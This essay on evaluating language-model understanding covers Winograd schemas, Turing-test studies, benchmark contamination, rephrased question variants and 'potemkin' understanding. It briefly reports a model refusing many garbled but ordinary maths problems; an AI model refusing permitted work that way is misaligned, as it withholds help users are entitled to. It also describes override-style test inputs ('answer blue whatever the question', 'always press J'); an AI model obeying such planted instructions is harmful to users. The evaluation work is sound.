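Another group released WinoGrande, a harder collection of more than 43,000 sentences, and used an algorithm to filter out those with giveaway associations. Models later reached human scores on that too. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) accept that machines have beaten Levesque's test, which two of them had helped him develop. They treat working out pronouns as a surrogate for common sense, so a machine can master it and still lack much of the rest of common sense. Elazar makes a similar point to Ananya, that a good score on these collections shows skill at identifying what pronouns refer to. This is fair, though it also applies to any exam that tests a large subject through a small sample.

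### The octopus and the bear

French and Levesque each proposed a type of question. In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued more generally, in *Climbing towards NLU*, that a system trained only on text cannot learn what any of it means.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

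Bender and Koller allow that the octopus could manage small talk. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it could reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say this sort of thing. A would find the answer meaningful, but only because she supplied the meaning. When an angry bear attacks and A urgently asks how to make a weapon from the few sticks she has, Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

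Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate, which usually involves things outside language. The octopus receives only the expressions. Bender and Koller hold that no amount of expressions can reveal the relation, and that a listener needs it to give useful help in a new situation. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it a similar plea for help.

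Current chatbots give competent answers to the same plea. They typically advise A not to run, to back away slowly and make herself look large, and to use the sticks only if the bear attacks. They can change the advice if she adds that she has a rope or that a cliff is behind her. The example must be in many models' training material, so an examiner should use a different emergency. But people regularly ask chatbots for practical help with unfamiliar combinations of circumstances, and often get it.

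Bender and Koller anticipated the objection that more text might be enough. They answered that people keep finding new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. Like the argument against Block's table, this rules out only memorising, since the octopus could have learned compact rules instead.

Another reply is that the octopus overheard two people chatting, while a language model is trained on survival manuals. Most people who know what to do about a bear also learned it by reading or being told. Bender and Koller could answer that those people have at least seen sticks and animals, so they can connect the advice to the world.

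Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested how much of that connection is missing. They gave language models trained only on text a few examples linking the names of colours to numerical colour codes, then asked about other colours. The largest model could often match names and codes for colours that were not among the examples. It had apparently learned from text how colours relate to one another, so a few examples were enough to place many of the rest. This weakens the claim that words alone reveal nothing about how they relate to the world, although the model did need those few examples.

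Many current systems, unlike the octopus, work with more than text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "language model" broadly enough to include systems that process images and tool commands, and describes agents that act, observe the effects and adjust. Such a system's success can't refute a claim about learning from text alone. The bear attack still matters because Bender and Koller offered it as the point where behaviour would reveal a lack of understanding. They can still hold that a model's words lack meaning in their sense, but then the bear attack no longer tests for that meaning, and they need to name something that would.

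### What people ask in a Turing test

Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of picking out the machine after five minutes of questioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes some early claims of success. PC Therapist fooled half of its judges in 1991, and Eugene Goostman fooled a third in 2014. Both trials were too small to show how an average interrogator would do.

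Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a much better experiment, which they first reported in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026 as *Large Language Models Pass a Standard Three-Party Turing Test*. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes the design. Interrogators played Turing's game for five minutes, messaging the person and the machine at the same time on a split screen. Nearly 500 people took part, some of them students at the university and others recruited online. In some conditions, the researchers instructed the model to adopt a persona, meaning a particular human character and writing style.

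| Machine | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used its persona, interrogators identified the real person only 27% of the time, which is worse than chance. They judged LLaMa to be the human 56% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. UC San Diego reports that models could also pass in a replication with longer, fifteen-minute conversations.

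The same table shows that the game hardly measured knowledge. ELIZA, the simple program from the 1960s, did as well as GPT-4o, which can answer questions on almost any academic subject. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without adding to its knowledge. Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

Sounding human and knowing a subject can call for different answers. In an example from Turing's paper, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105,621, which is a hundred too low. A reply like that might help a machine seem human, but it would be wrong in an arithmetic exam.

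Interrogators could have made the conversation more like an exam, but they rarely did. In Jones and Bergen's recent studies, only 3% of conversations contained a question about logic or mathematics, and fewer than 6% contained other general knowledge questions. Even the answers to those questions would have been hard to interpret, since a very good answer might have revealed that it came from a machine.

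*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) recounts a 1995 warning from Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford that passing the Turing test might show only that the interrogator wasn't clever enough to ask informative questions. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Ordinary users chat with a model and accept it as intelligent, while an expert looks for weaknesses and compares it with an ideally intelligent person. Rapaport thinks this partly explains why people disagree about whether models have passed. He argues that there are many Turing-like tests, and that it would be better to ask whether a system passes many of them with many judges.

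### When the interrogator is a model

Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, replaced the human with a second model. The judge talks, with equal probability, to either another copy of itself or a different model told to imitate it, and has to say which. The imitator passes if the judge's accuracy is no more than 50% plus a small allowance. The researchers ran 2,160 of these games among nine models.

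Longer questioning helped strong judges a lot. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude was right 40% of the time after one turn and 90% after three or more. But the much smaller Ministral 8B, like Dr Fox's audience, gained little from the chance to ask questions. Gemini almost always fooled it, however many turns it had.

The judges mostly tried to identify one another by manner. Of the games where the researchers could classify the questions, 88.5% included a question about identity, style or self-description, 62.6% included a substantive question, on a subject such as mathematics, science or coding, and only 7.2% had substantive questions alone. In one game, Claude asked whether its partner was performing "Claude-ness" more than usual. Gemini, which was impersonating Claude, admitted to being theatrical. Claude grew more suspicious because the answers were so well judged, but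 eventually decided it was talking to another Claude.

Mitropolsky and colleagues nevertheless found that the game ranks models much as ordinary benchmarks do. They scored each model by averaging how often it fooled others and how often it judged correctly. The resulting ranking differs from one leading index of model ability by only two swaps of adjacent models. They see this as new evidence that imitation games can reflect real capability.

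That may be true across a wide range of models, since the better ones tend to be better at most things, but it doesn't make the game a good test of what a particular model knows. GPT-5.4 fooled other models 91% of the time but was right only 55% of the time as a judge, so the average combines two different skills. The paper also proves that a password can defeat an imitator. If every copy of a model had the same secret word in its configuration, the judge could ask for it and catch any outsider, however knowledgeable. A model's habits of phrasing can identify it in much the same way. When the researchers forbade questions about identity and style, most results held up, but some changed, especially when Claude was the judge.

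Models are not always good at spotting AI systems, either. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven chatbots tried to tell humans from AI systems. They identified only three AI participants in 98 tests.

### Weak tasks or acquired knowledge

Both explanations are true of some of these results. The Turing test was a weak test of knowledge because a machine could pass on conversational style, and interrogators seldom tested anything else. Some Winograd schemas were weak because of their wording. Good advice about the bear and human-like ratings of colours and tastes are harder to explain away. By the definition used here, a model that keeps giving sensible answers about new emergencies knows something about emergencies, even if it learned this from text.

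A person who favours the weak-task explanation can always suggest that there is another cue nobody has found. That was a reasonable suspicion about Turney's program, and French and Labiouse confirmed it with a few new questions. It is less convincing when a single model can explain a pronoun, rate an invented word and adapt its advice about a bear. The model would need either a separate trick for each task or one trick that works for all three, and a trick that works on enough different tasks starts to look like knowledge. However, all of these tasks are conversations about everyday life, which a language model has read a great deal about, so success on them is much weaker evidence of knowledge about subjects that people seldom write about.

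The weakest part of these arguments was the designers' confidence that a machine could not pass without understanding. Shieber could calculate a limit for a machine that stores replies, because he knew how such a machine works. French, Levesque, and Bender and Koller had no similar calculation to rule out every other way of passing. French could think of only one practical way to acquire human associations, which was to live a human life, but a machine could learn many of them from text.

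A task can also lose its value without changing. When Levesque proposed his schemas, existing programs had no good way to exploit the cues in them, so a pass would have been strong evidence of common sense. By 2019, language models could use those cues, so a pass on the same sentences was weaker evidence.

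## Changing the question to defeat memorised answers

An examiner who suspects that a question has become too familiar can often still test knowledge by using a variant of it. She takes a question that the examinee answers correctly and changes something that a memorised answer depends on, without changing the knowledge needed to answer it. She then compares the scores on the two versions. Someone who knows the subject should do about as well on both, while someone who only memorised the answer should do worse on the variant.

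Changing a question so that its right answer changes is especially revealing, because someone who memorised the original may still give the old answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) does this with maths problems that a model has already solved. It changes one number in each problem but leaves years and fractions alone, because editing them could produce nonsense. Repeating the old answer is stronger evidence of memorisation than giving a different wrong answer, since an ordinary mistake would rarely produce exactly that number.

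### How test questions get into training material

Companies train language models on text from the web, where benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, often appear with their answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) lists other ways that test material reaches models: blogs and teaching materials discuss the questions, companies give models extra training on exercises that resemble the test, and some developers train on the test itself to raise their score. Ananya reports that OpenAI acknowledged finding parts of two benchmarks in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends replacing a set of programming tasks that the company had published less than two years earlier, because the tasks were increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen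 them in training.

Deleting exact copies of test questions from the training data doesn't remove questions that have the same meaning but different words, which *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) calls "soft" contamination. Rewording a test question also has limited value, since the model may have seen a similar version.

### Kinds of change

Suppose the original question is "A train travels at 60 kilometres an hour for 3 hours. How far does it go?" The answer is 180 kilometres.

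| Change | Variant | Right answer | Why someone who knows might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | A journey by rail lasts 3 hours at a steady 60 km/h. What distance does it cover? | 180 km | The new wording is unclear |
| Indirect reference | The train travels at 60 km/h for as many hours as a triangle has sides. How far does it go? | 180 km | They have to work out what the description refers to |
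| Irrelevant addition | The train travels at 60 km/h for 3 hours with 40 passengers. How far does it go? | 180 km | They assume that every number matters |
| New numbers | The train travels at 70 km/h for 4 hours. How far does it go? | 280 km | The arithmetic is harder |
| Different unknown | The train covers 180 km in 3 hours. How fast does it go? | 60 km/h | They have to work backwards |
| Altered rule | The train covers 1 km a minute, and an hour has 50 minutes. How far does it go in 3 hours? | 150 km | Habit gets in the way |
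| Contradictory instruction | Answer "blue", whatever the question is. How far does the train go? | Blue | They take the instruction for a mistake |

Even simple rewording can change many of a model's answers. Ananya describes a study in which Erik Arakelyan and colleagues asked six models whether one sentence implied, contradicted or had no bearing on another. For example, "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" implies "Sweat built up upon his face". The researchers took pairs that the models had judged correctly and reworded the second sentence, in this case to "The sweat had built up on his face", and people checked that the meaning was unchanged. Models changed as many as 58% of their decisions on sentences that were not in their training data. The models couldn't have memorised answers for those sentences, so a drop in accuracy after rewording shows that a model depends on wording,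 but not necessarily that the test was in its training data.

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 collection by Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned school arithmetic problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. The same researchers also added irrelevant details. Around that time, Nouha Dziri's team found that models such as GPT-4 could multiply one-digit and two-digit numbers perfectly but got hardly any four-digit and five-digit problems right. Ananya reports that the team then gave GPT-3 extra training on a large set of multiplication problems, holding back a fifth of them. The model was nearly perfect on the problems it had trained on and did poorly on the rest. Covering every pair of five-digit numbers would have taken about 8.1 billion examples and cost more than $12 million. That full set would be a small-scale version of Levesque's impossible book of sums, and GPT-3 had not learned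 the general method that would make it unnecessary.

Sometimes the examiner can keep the situation and the numbers but ask for something else. *ReverseMath* (2026) builds pairs of problems that share a context but require different quantities, like the train's speed in the table. It also warns that a model may both memorise and reason. A model may have stored an answer that it could also have worked out, so evidence of memorisation doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge.

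In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested language models on familiar tasks with changed rules. One problem asks for 27 + 62 in base nine, where counting goes from 8 straight to 10. Seven and two make nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. Two, six and the carried 1 make nine again, so the total is 100. Anyone who answers 89 is using ordinary addition, and base nine has no digit 9. GPT-4 beat chance in base nine but did far better in base ten, so it had some general ability to add, along with a habit that worked only in base ten. Most people have the same habit and would need a minute with pencil and paper to solve the problem.

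### A hundred questions put to six models

MMLU is a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from anatomy to law. Reddy M and Karmakar took 100 of its questions from six subjects and had GPT-4o write two variants of each: a paraphrase, and an indirect version that described the important things in the question by an associated fact instead of naming them. Six models answered all three forms, averaging 61.5% correct on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

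The researchers had also estimated how much of MMLU is on the web, using nine other questions from each of the 57 subjects. They counted a question as contaminated if search results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this measure, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. The table shows the drop in each subject alongside the contamination rate for the subject's broad category.

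| Subject | Original | Indirect | Drop in points | Category | Contamination in category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 63.5% | 43.7% | 19.8 | Professional | 12.7% |
| Ethics | 61.5% | 41.6% | 19.8 | Humanities | 10.3% |
| Computer science | 67.7% | 54.1% | 13.5 | Science and maths | 18.1% |
| Biology | 79.2% | 70.8% | 8.3 | Science and maths | 18.1% |
| Mathematics | 41.6% | 36.5% | 5.1 | Science and maths | 18.1% |
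| History | 82.3% | 80.2% | 2.1 | Humanities | 10.3% |

Reddy M and Karmakar's own figures don't support their claim that the biggest drops came in the most contaminated subjects. Science and maths had the most contamination, but law and ethics had the biggest drops. History and ethics are in the same category, yet they were at opposite ends of the range of drops. To link the drops to contamination, the researchers paired law with accounting, where four of nine questions were contaminated, and ethics with philosophy, where six of nine were. None of the subjects, including law, ethics and the other four, is among the fifteen most contaminated that they list.

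The scores on the original questions are also inconsistent. They average 66.0% in the breakdown by subject but 61.5% in the breakdown by model, although both should be averaging the same answers. The two breakdowns agree for the indirect versions. If the subject figures and those for the other four models are right, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini must have averaged about 69% on the originals instead of the reported 56%, and lost about 15 points instead of 2. So the finding that GPT-4o is nearly unaffected by indirect wording may well result from an error in the baseline. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it was answering variants it wrote itself.

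A separate experiment tested directly whether models had stored the questions. The researchers hid one wrong option, told the model which option was right, and asked it to supply the missing text. On average, models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14% of the time. This suggests memorisation, because knowing a subject doesn't tell anyone which wrong answer an examiner made up, though some options are easy to guess from the others ("both", "neither", "only the first"). The headline figure is much higher, with 72.5% of the questions showing signs of memorisation, but it includes options that the model reproduced only in part and single missing words that it filled in, which a good reader can often do from context. The researchers didn't try the same tasks on newly written questions, which would have shown how often models succeed without having seen the questions before.

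The results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, look like a technical fault. It got only 29% of the original questions right, when guessing would give 25%. It never reproduced a hidden option or word exactly, yet it matched at least half of the hidden option 77% of the time, more often than any other model. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that it had stored the questions' gist without their wording. A simpler explanation is that the marking program was reading the model's long working along with its answer. That text would contain many of the right words but never match exactly. The model's score was also already so close to guessing that it could not fall much when the wording changed, so we can't conclude anything from its small drop.

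### The same drop from different causes

Average scores don't show how many questions a model got right in one version and wrong in the other. Two models could each get 80 of 100 original questions right and 73 of the variants, even if many more results changed for one model than for the other. Comparing each original with its own variant shows how many changed.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
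| Right on both | 73 | 60 |
| Right on the original only | 7 | 20 |
| Right on the variant only | 0 | 13 |
| Wrong on both | 20 | 7 |

Only the pairs in the middle two rows help show whether the variants were harder for the model. If the change made no difference, each of those pairs would be like a coin toss, equally likely to go either way. Model B's result changed on 33 questions, and 33 coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 20 to 13 about 30% of the time, so its drop could easily be noise. Model A's result changed on only seven questions, but always for the worse. Seven coin tosses all land the same way less than 2% of the time (2 × ½⁷).

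So Model A's drop is probably real, but the examiner still has to read the seven questions. Suppose that in four of them the rewriting accidentally changed the right answer, and nobody corrected the answer key. Those four questions, rather than memorisation, would then explain most of the drop. Without them, Model A would have 76 of the remaining 96 originals right and 73 of the variants, and three changes would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

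This matters for the law result above because the study used about 17 questions per subject, and all six models saw the same ones. If a single rewrite turned a question that every model got right into one that every model got wrong, the law score would fall by about 6 points. Three or four bad rewrites would account for the whole drop. The examiner needs more questions rather than more models, because additional models would get the same faulty questions wrong.

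Making variants only of the questions that the examinee got right also makes the score drop. A model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest will get about 70 right, ten of them by luck. If the examiner rewrites only those 70 and the model guesses again on the ten it doesn't know, it will get the 60 right and two or three of the ten. Its score falls from 100% to about 89%, even though it has memorised nothing. Arakelyan and colleagues selected their sentences in this way, so some of the changed decisions they counted were probably lucky guesses that failed the second time. Examiners can avoid this by making variants of every question, including those the examinee got wrong, and by asking some of the originals twice to see how much the answers vary without any rewriting.

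### Telling Centaur to press J

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) built it by further training Meta's Llama model on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The model reads an experiment's instructions and a record of what a participant has seen and chosen so far, then predicts their next choice. It did this better than theories designed for particular experiments, including for people whose data it had never seen.

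In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) suspected that Centaur was using surface cues. They took the four experiments on which it did best and altered its input in three ways: removing the instructions, removing everything except the sequence of past choices, or replacing the instructions with an order to always output the letter J, whatever came before or after.

Liu and Ding altered Centaur's prompts and measured how well it predicted the choices people had made. When told to choose option J, it still predicted those choices better than the specialised theories on all four tasks. The same was true when it had no instructions. Given only the past choices, it beat the theories on two of the four tasks. But every alteration made its predictions significantly worse, so it was using some of what they had removed. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*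 reports that the researchers told Centaur to choose option A and that it kept choosing the correct answers, but the letter was J, and the tasks had no correct answers in the usual sense.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions, but the J test is a doubtful basis for that conclusion because they left the record of the person's earlier choices in place. Centaur was therefore given an instruction always to press J, followed by the record of someone who often pressed something else. Its task was to predict that person's next choice, but the test judges whether it obeyed the instruction. A human asked to make the same prediction would also ignore the instruction.

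The result with only past choices is better evidence of a shortcut. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can predict them fairly well without knowing what the experiment is about. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) had already found that Centaur could beat specialised theories when its input left out the task, and that it did worse than those theories on other tasks when the past choices were removed. The Centaur team had not answered Live Science's questions about the criticism when its article appeared. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that four tasks were too few to refute the whole approach, but enough to shift the burden of proof.

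Oh and Gobet (2026), who are not part of Centaur's team, ran a larger test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained smaller models on the same data, then removed parts of the input to eight of them across 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's advantage over random prediction remained.

| What the model could read | Advantage over random prediction that remained |
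|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| The same layout, with vague words such as "a shape" or "some points" in place of the details | −12% |
| Past choices, with a minimal list of the options | −26% |

Removing the instructions reduced the models' performance only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found, but removing what participants saw and what happened after their choices eliminated it. Oh and Gobet accept that past choices were enough on the two tasks where Xie and Zhu found this, but across Oh and Gobet's own set of tasks, which included those two, past choices were not enough on average. This makes it unlikely that such models rely on past choices alone, though Oh and Gobet tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Centaur has 70 billion.

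The negative figures show that the strange input misled the models as well as depriving them of information. A model that only lacked information could score zero by spreading its predictions evenly over the options, and only confident, wrong predictions would bring it below zero. Some of the loss is therefore due to unfamiliar text, and the details that participants saw matter somewhat less than the table suggests.

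Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of past trials in two experiments. In the first, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and each trial was independent of the others. Shuffling barely changed the models' predictions. In the second, people chose between money now and more money later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling changed these predictions, as it should. A model that ignored the past trials would have passed the first test and failed the second, so the two tests together are much more informative than either alone.

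### Results on models from 2026

Recent models from the leading companies hold up much better than GPT-4 did. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) garbled problems from AIME, an American maths contest for strong school students, in 13 reversible ways. For example, they reversed words, wrote the problem back and forth across a grid, or alternated its words with those of a second problem. They told the model how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly coped. Models that anyone can download and run lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and up to 100% on some kinds of garbling.

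Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the garbled problems. A marking program counts a refusal as a wrong answer, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model can do the maths.

Golikov and colleagues chose garbling because changing the numbers in a problem leaves it unclear whether a model failed at the reasoning or the arithmetic. But garbling has a similar drawback, since a model may fail to decode the text and never reach the maths. Its working may also exceed the length limit the researchers set, in which case they counted the answer as wrong. They therefore ran a second experiment without garbling, in which models solved several ordinary problems in a row and only the last one counted. The openly published models did worse as the number of problems grew. This suggests that a variant can lower a model's score just by taking longer to work through.

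A model can also have seen the questions without gaining much from it. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the tests that Anthropic published for its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that most of the questions and answers in CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark about scientific charts, were in the training material. Anthropic made new versions of 100 questions, and every model tested scored slightly higher on them than on the originals. The company took this as a sign that memorisation had little effect. That is probably right, but the new versions may have been a little easier, which would hide a small benefit from memory. Anthropic left out the results for another benchmark because its images had turned up in the training material and the company couldn't make equivalent variants.

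### Making sure the variant is fair

All of these studies depend on the variant being no harder than the original. If it is harder, people who know the subject will also do worse on it, and the examiner can measure the drop. Suppose a model gets 90% of the originals and 78% of the variants right, while people who know the subject and have seen neither version get 85% and 77%. The people's score drops by 8 points and the model's by 12, so only 4 points of the model's drop need another explanation. Each person should see only one version of a question, because working through the first would help with the second. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest testing new questions on people in future work, but their study had no human comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 20 points lost in law a lawyer would also have lost.

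A model whose training ended before the test came out can serve as a control. It can't have memorised the answers, so any drop in its score on the variants is because the variants are harder.

With numerical questions, the examiner can match difficulty more directly by generating dozens of versions with random numbers and treating the published version as one of them. If the model does better on the published version than on nearly all the others, familiarity is the likely reason. The random numbers have to be as easy to work with as the originals, because exam writers like whole-number answers.

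To check for ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys, the examiner can have two experts answer every variant without seeing the key, then repair or discard any question where their answers differ from each other or from the key. For arithmetic questions, a short program can calculate the key.

A variant that is too hard is still useful if memorisers rarely pass it, because a pass remains good evidence of real knowledge. The extra difficulty, like nerves or a strange format, mainly weakens the evidence from a fail, since people who understand the material may fail too. An examiner therefore shouldn't accuse someone of having learned the answers by heart because they failed such a variant.

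## Asking people and models to use a concept as well as explain it

An examiner can expose a remembered answer by changing a question's wording or numbers, or by testing the same concept with a different task. After a candidate explains a principle, the examiner can ask them to recognise an example of it, make one up, or predict what will happen in a real case. Someone who has learned only the explanation will often get stuck, because they may not know what its words apply to.

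### Physics students who could recite the law

In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), the physicist Richard Feynman describes a class he taught in Rio de Janeiro in the early 1950s. The students had strips of Polaroid, a plastic that lets through only light vibrating in one direction, and he asked how they could tell which direction that was. Nobody knew, even after he suggested looking at the light reflected from the bay outside. They could recite that light reflected at a certain angle from a material with a refractive index vibrates in one direction, and they could say which direction, but they hadn't realised that the sea was such a material.

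Feynman also watched a student do very well in an oral exam. The student explained correctly that a ray passing at a slant through a flat sheet of glass comes out parallel to its original path but shifted sideways, and he calculated the shift. Afterwards Feynman held up a book, told him to imagine it was made of glass, and asked what would happen to the view through it if he tilted it. The student said the image would turn by twice the angle, which is what happens with a mirror.

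Feynman told these stories decades later and meant them to entertain. But physics teachers have since measured the same gap in thousands of students, using the Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. It has about thirty multiple-choice questions on force and motion, written in everyday language and requiring almost no calculation. One asks about the forces when a large truck collides head-on with a small car. The forces are equal, by Newton's third law, but many students who can state the law answer that the truck exerts the greater force.

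Basing the wrong options on common student mistakes lowers the false-pass rate. Someone guessing among five options is right a fifth of the time, while someone who believes that heavier things push harder will almost always pick the wrong option. When Eric Mazur gave the test to his students at Harvard, one of them asked whether to answer according to what he had taught them or according to how she thought about these things.

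In 1998 Richard Hake collected results on this and a similar test for 6,542 students in 62 introductory courses. He measured each class's gain as a share of the gain that was possible:

gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

Ordinary courses, taught mostly through lectures and standard exercises, had an average gain of 0.23. A class that started at 40% would finish at about 54%. Courses in which students regularly worked through conceptual questions and discussed them gained 0.48 on average, which would take the same class to about 69%. Teachers sent in their own results, and those who had redesigned their courses were probably keener than most, so some of the difference may come from the teachers. The low gain in ordinary courses is harder to dismiss, and most of those students went on to pass mechanics.

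### When a test for people fails on a machine

The inventory works because people misunderstand force in only a few ways, which were already documented when it was written. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this observation to explain when a few questions are enough to test understanding.

They call a rule that sorts every possible case into valid and invalid an interpretation of a concept. An interpretation f gives 1 for a case it accepts and 0 for a case it rejects, and f* is the correct interpretation. The interpretations that people might hold, right or wrong, form a set F_h. A set of cases S is then a keystone set if it is the smallest for which the following is true:

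if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

So a person who gets every case in S right must have the concept right. For example, a leap year is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. Suppose people get this wrong in only two ways. Some think every fourth year is a leap year, and others think century years never are. The last column of the table shows an invented machine that has memorised the answers for 1900 and 2000, the usual textbook examples, and otherwise answers yes for any year ending in 0, 4 or 8.

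| Year | Correct answer | "Every fourth year" | "Never a century year" | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | No | **Yes** | No | No |
| 2000 | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| 2010 | No | No | No | **Yes** |
| 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** |

The years 1900 and 2000 form a keystone set because each can be used to detect one of the mistakes people make. The model gets both right but fails on 2010 and 2012, which even people with the wrong rule get right. An examiner who had tested her questions on people would probably have dropped those two as too easy.

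Mancoridis and colleagues call such failures potemkins, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They show that keystone sets are valid for language models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people can. That condition is stricter than necessary, because the test would still work for a model that misunderstood in inhuman ways, provided each misunderstanding produced at least one wrong answer in the set. Adding 2012 to the set would catch the machine above. But the examiner has to know that such a mistake exists, and nobody has a catalogue of models' mistakes comparable to what physics teachers have learned about their students' mistakes.

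### Seven models and 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins by asking seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Of the 224 definitions, 94.2% were correct. Whenever a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify something as an example or non-example of the concept, to write an example that met certain conditions, and to edit a case so that it became an example or stopped being one.

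In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It was then asked to complete a poem in that scheme and supplied a word that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme. This last answer suggests that it knew something about rhyme but failed to use it while writing.

The paper's potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong after giving a correct definition. It was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. However, the researchers doubled the error rate for classifying, because a model can get half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing and they wanted a rate of 1 to stand for guessing. The models therefore classified about 27.5% of the examples wrongly, which is a lower error rate than for writing or editing, where the figures weren't doubled.

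| Share answered wrongly | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| All tasks together | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

In simple averages over the seven models, the weakest domain differed by task. Game theory was the domain where models were worst at writing examples but best at classifying them. A general failure to grasp game theory ought to hurt both.

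The game theory writing tasks were also awkward. For instance, a model might have to invent a game with an equilibrium (where neither player gains by changing plan) in which one player chooses the first action with a stated probability. This takes algebra as well as an understanding of the concept. Another condition, a symmetric game in which all the payoffs differ across both players, was impossible to meet. In a symmetric game, the players would swap payoffs if they swapped actions, so they must receive the same payoff when they choose the same action. Only some prompts about one of the nine concepts included this condition, so it can't explain much of the 71%, but a model that understood the concept could have failed because of it.

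The answer key for psychological biases raises a different doubt. The examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists judged whether each writer showed a given bias. The majority view became the right answer, so if the psychologists split two to one, a model that agreed with the third would be marked wrong.

### How much the potemkin rate can show

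Mancoridis and colleagues describe potemkins as combinations of answers that no human would give, but they didn't give the tasks to a group of people. They checked only by reading the models' mistakes, and they print some that a person who understood the concept would be unlikely to make. These examples are convincing, but we still don't know how often people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet misjudge one. The models got 21% of the game theory classifications wrong, which would be unremarkable if economics students got 20% wrong.

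Feynman's students also show that a definition is not a keystone for people, because they gave flawless definitions and couldn't use them. The paper concedes that a keystone set might need more than a definition, and tries adding classification questions. It counts a model as understanding a concept if it answers all ten further questions correctly. Larger keystone sets improved the results only modestly, which is evidence that one more question would not have fixed the test. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard, which a model that was right 90% of the time would meet only about 35% of the time.

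The mathematics also treats a single wrong answer as proof of a misunderstanding, because it assumes that a person or model either has the correct interpretation or doesn't. But people who know the leap-year rule occasionally slip and misread a date. An examiner can't tell how many of the 27.5% are slips without repeating the questions or comparing the results with people's.

The experiment does show that a correct definition from one of these models was weak evidence that it would use the concept correctly. This is true whether or not people have the same fault, and an examiner can respond by testing directly whether a model can use the concept.

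### Checking whether a model agrees with itself

Someone may misunderstand a concept consistently. A person who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will write incorrect haikus and judge them correct. Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models are consistent in this way or contradict themselves. They asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate conversation whether what it had written was an example.

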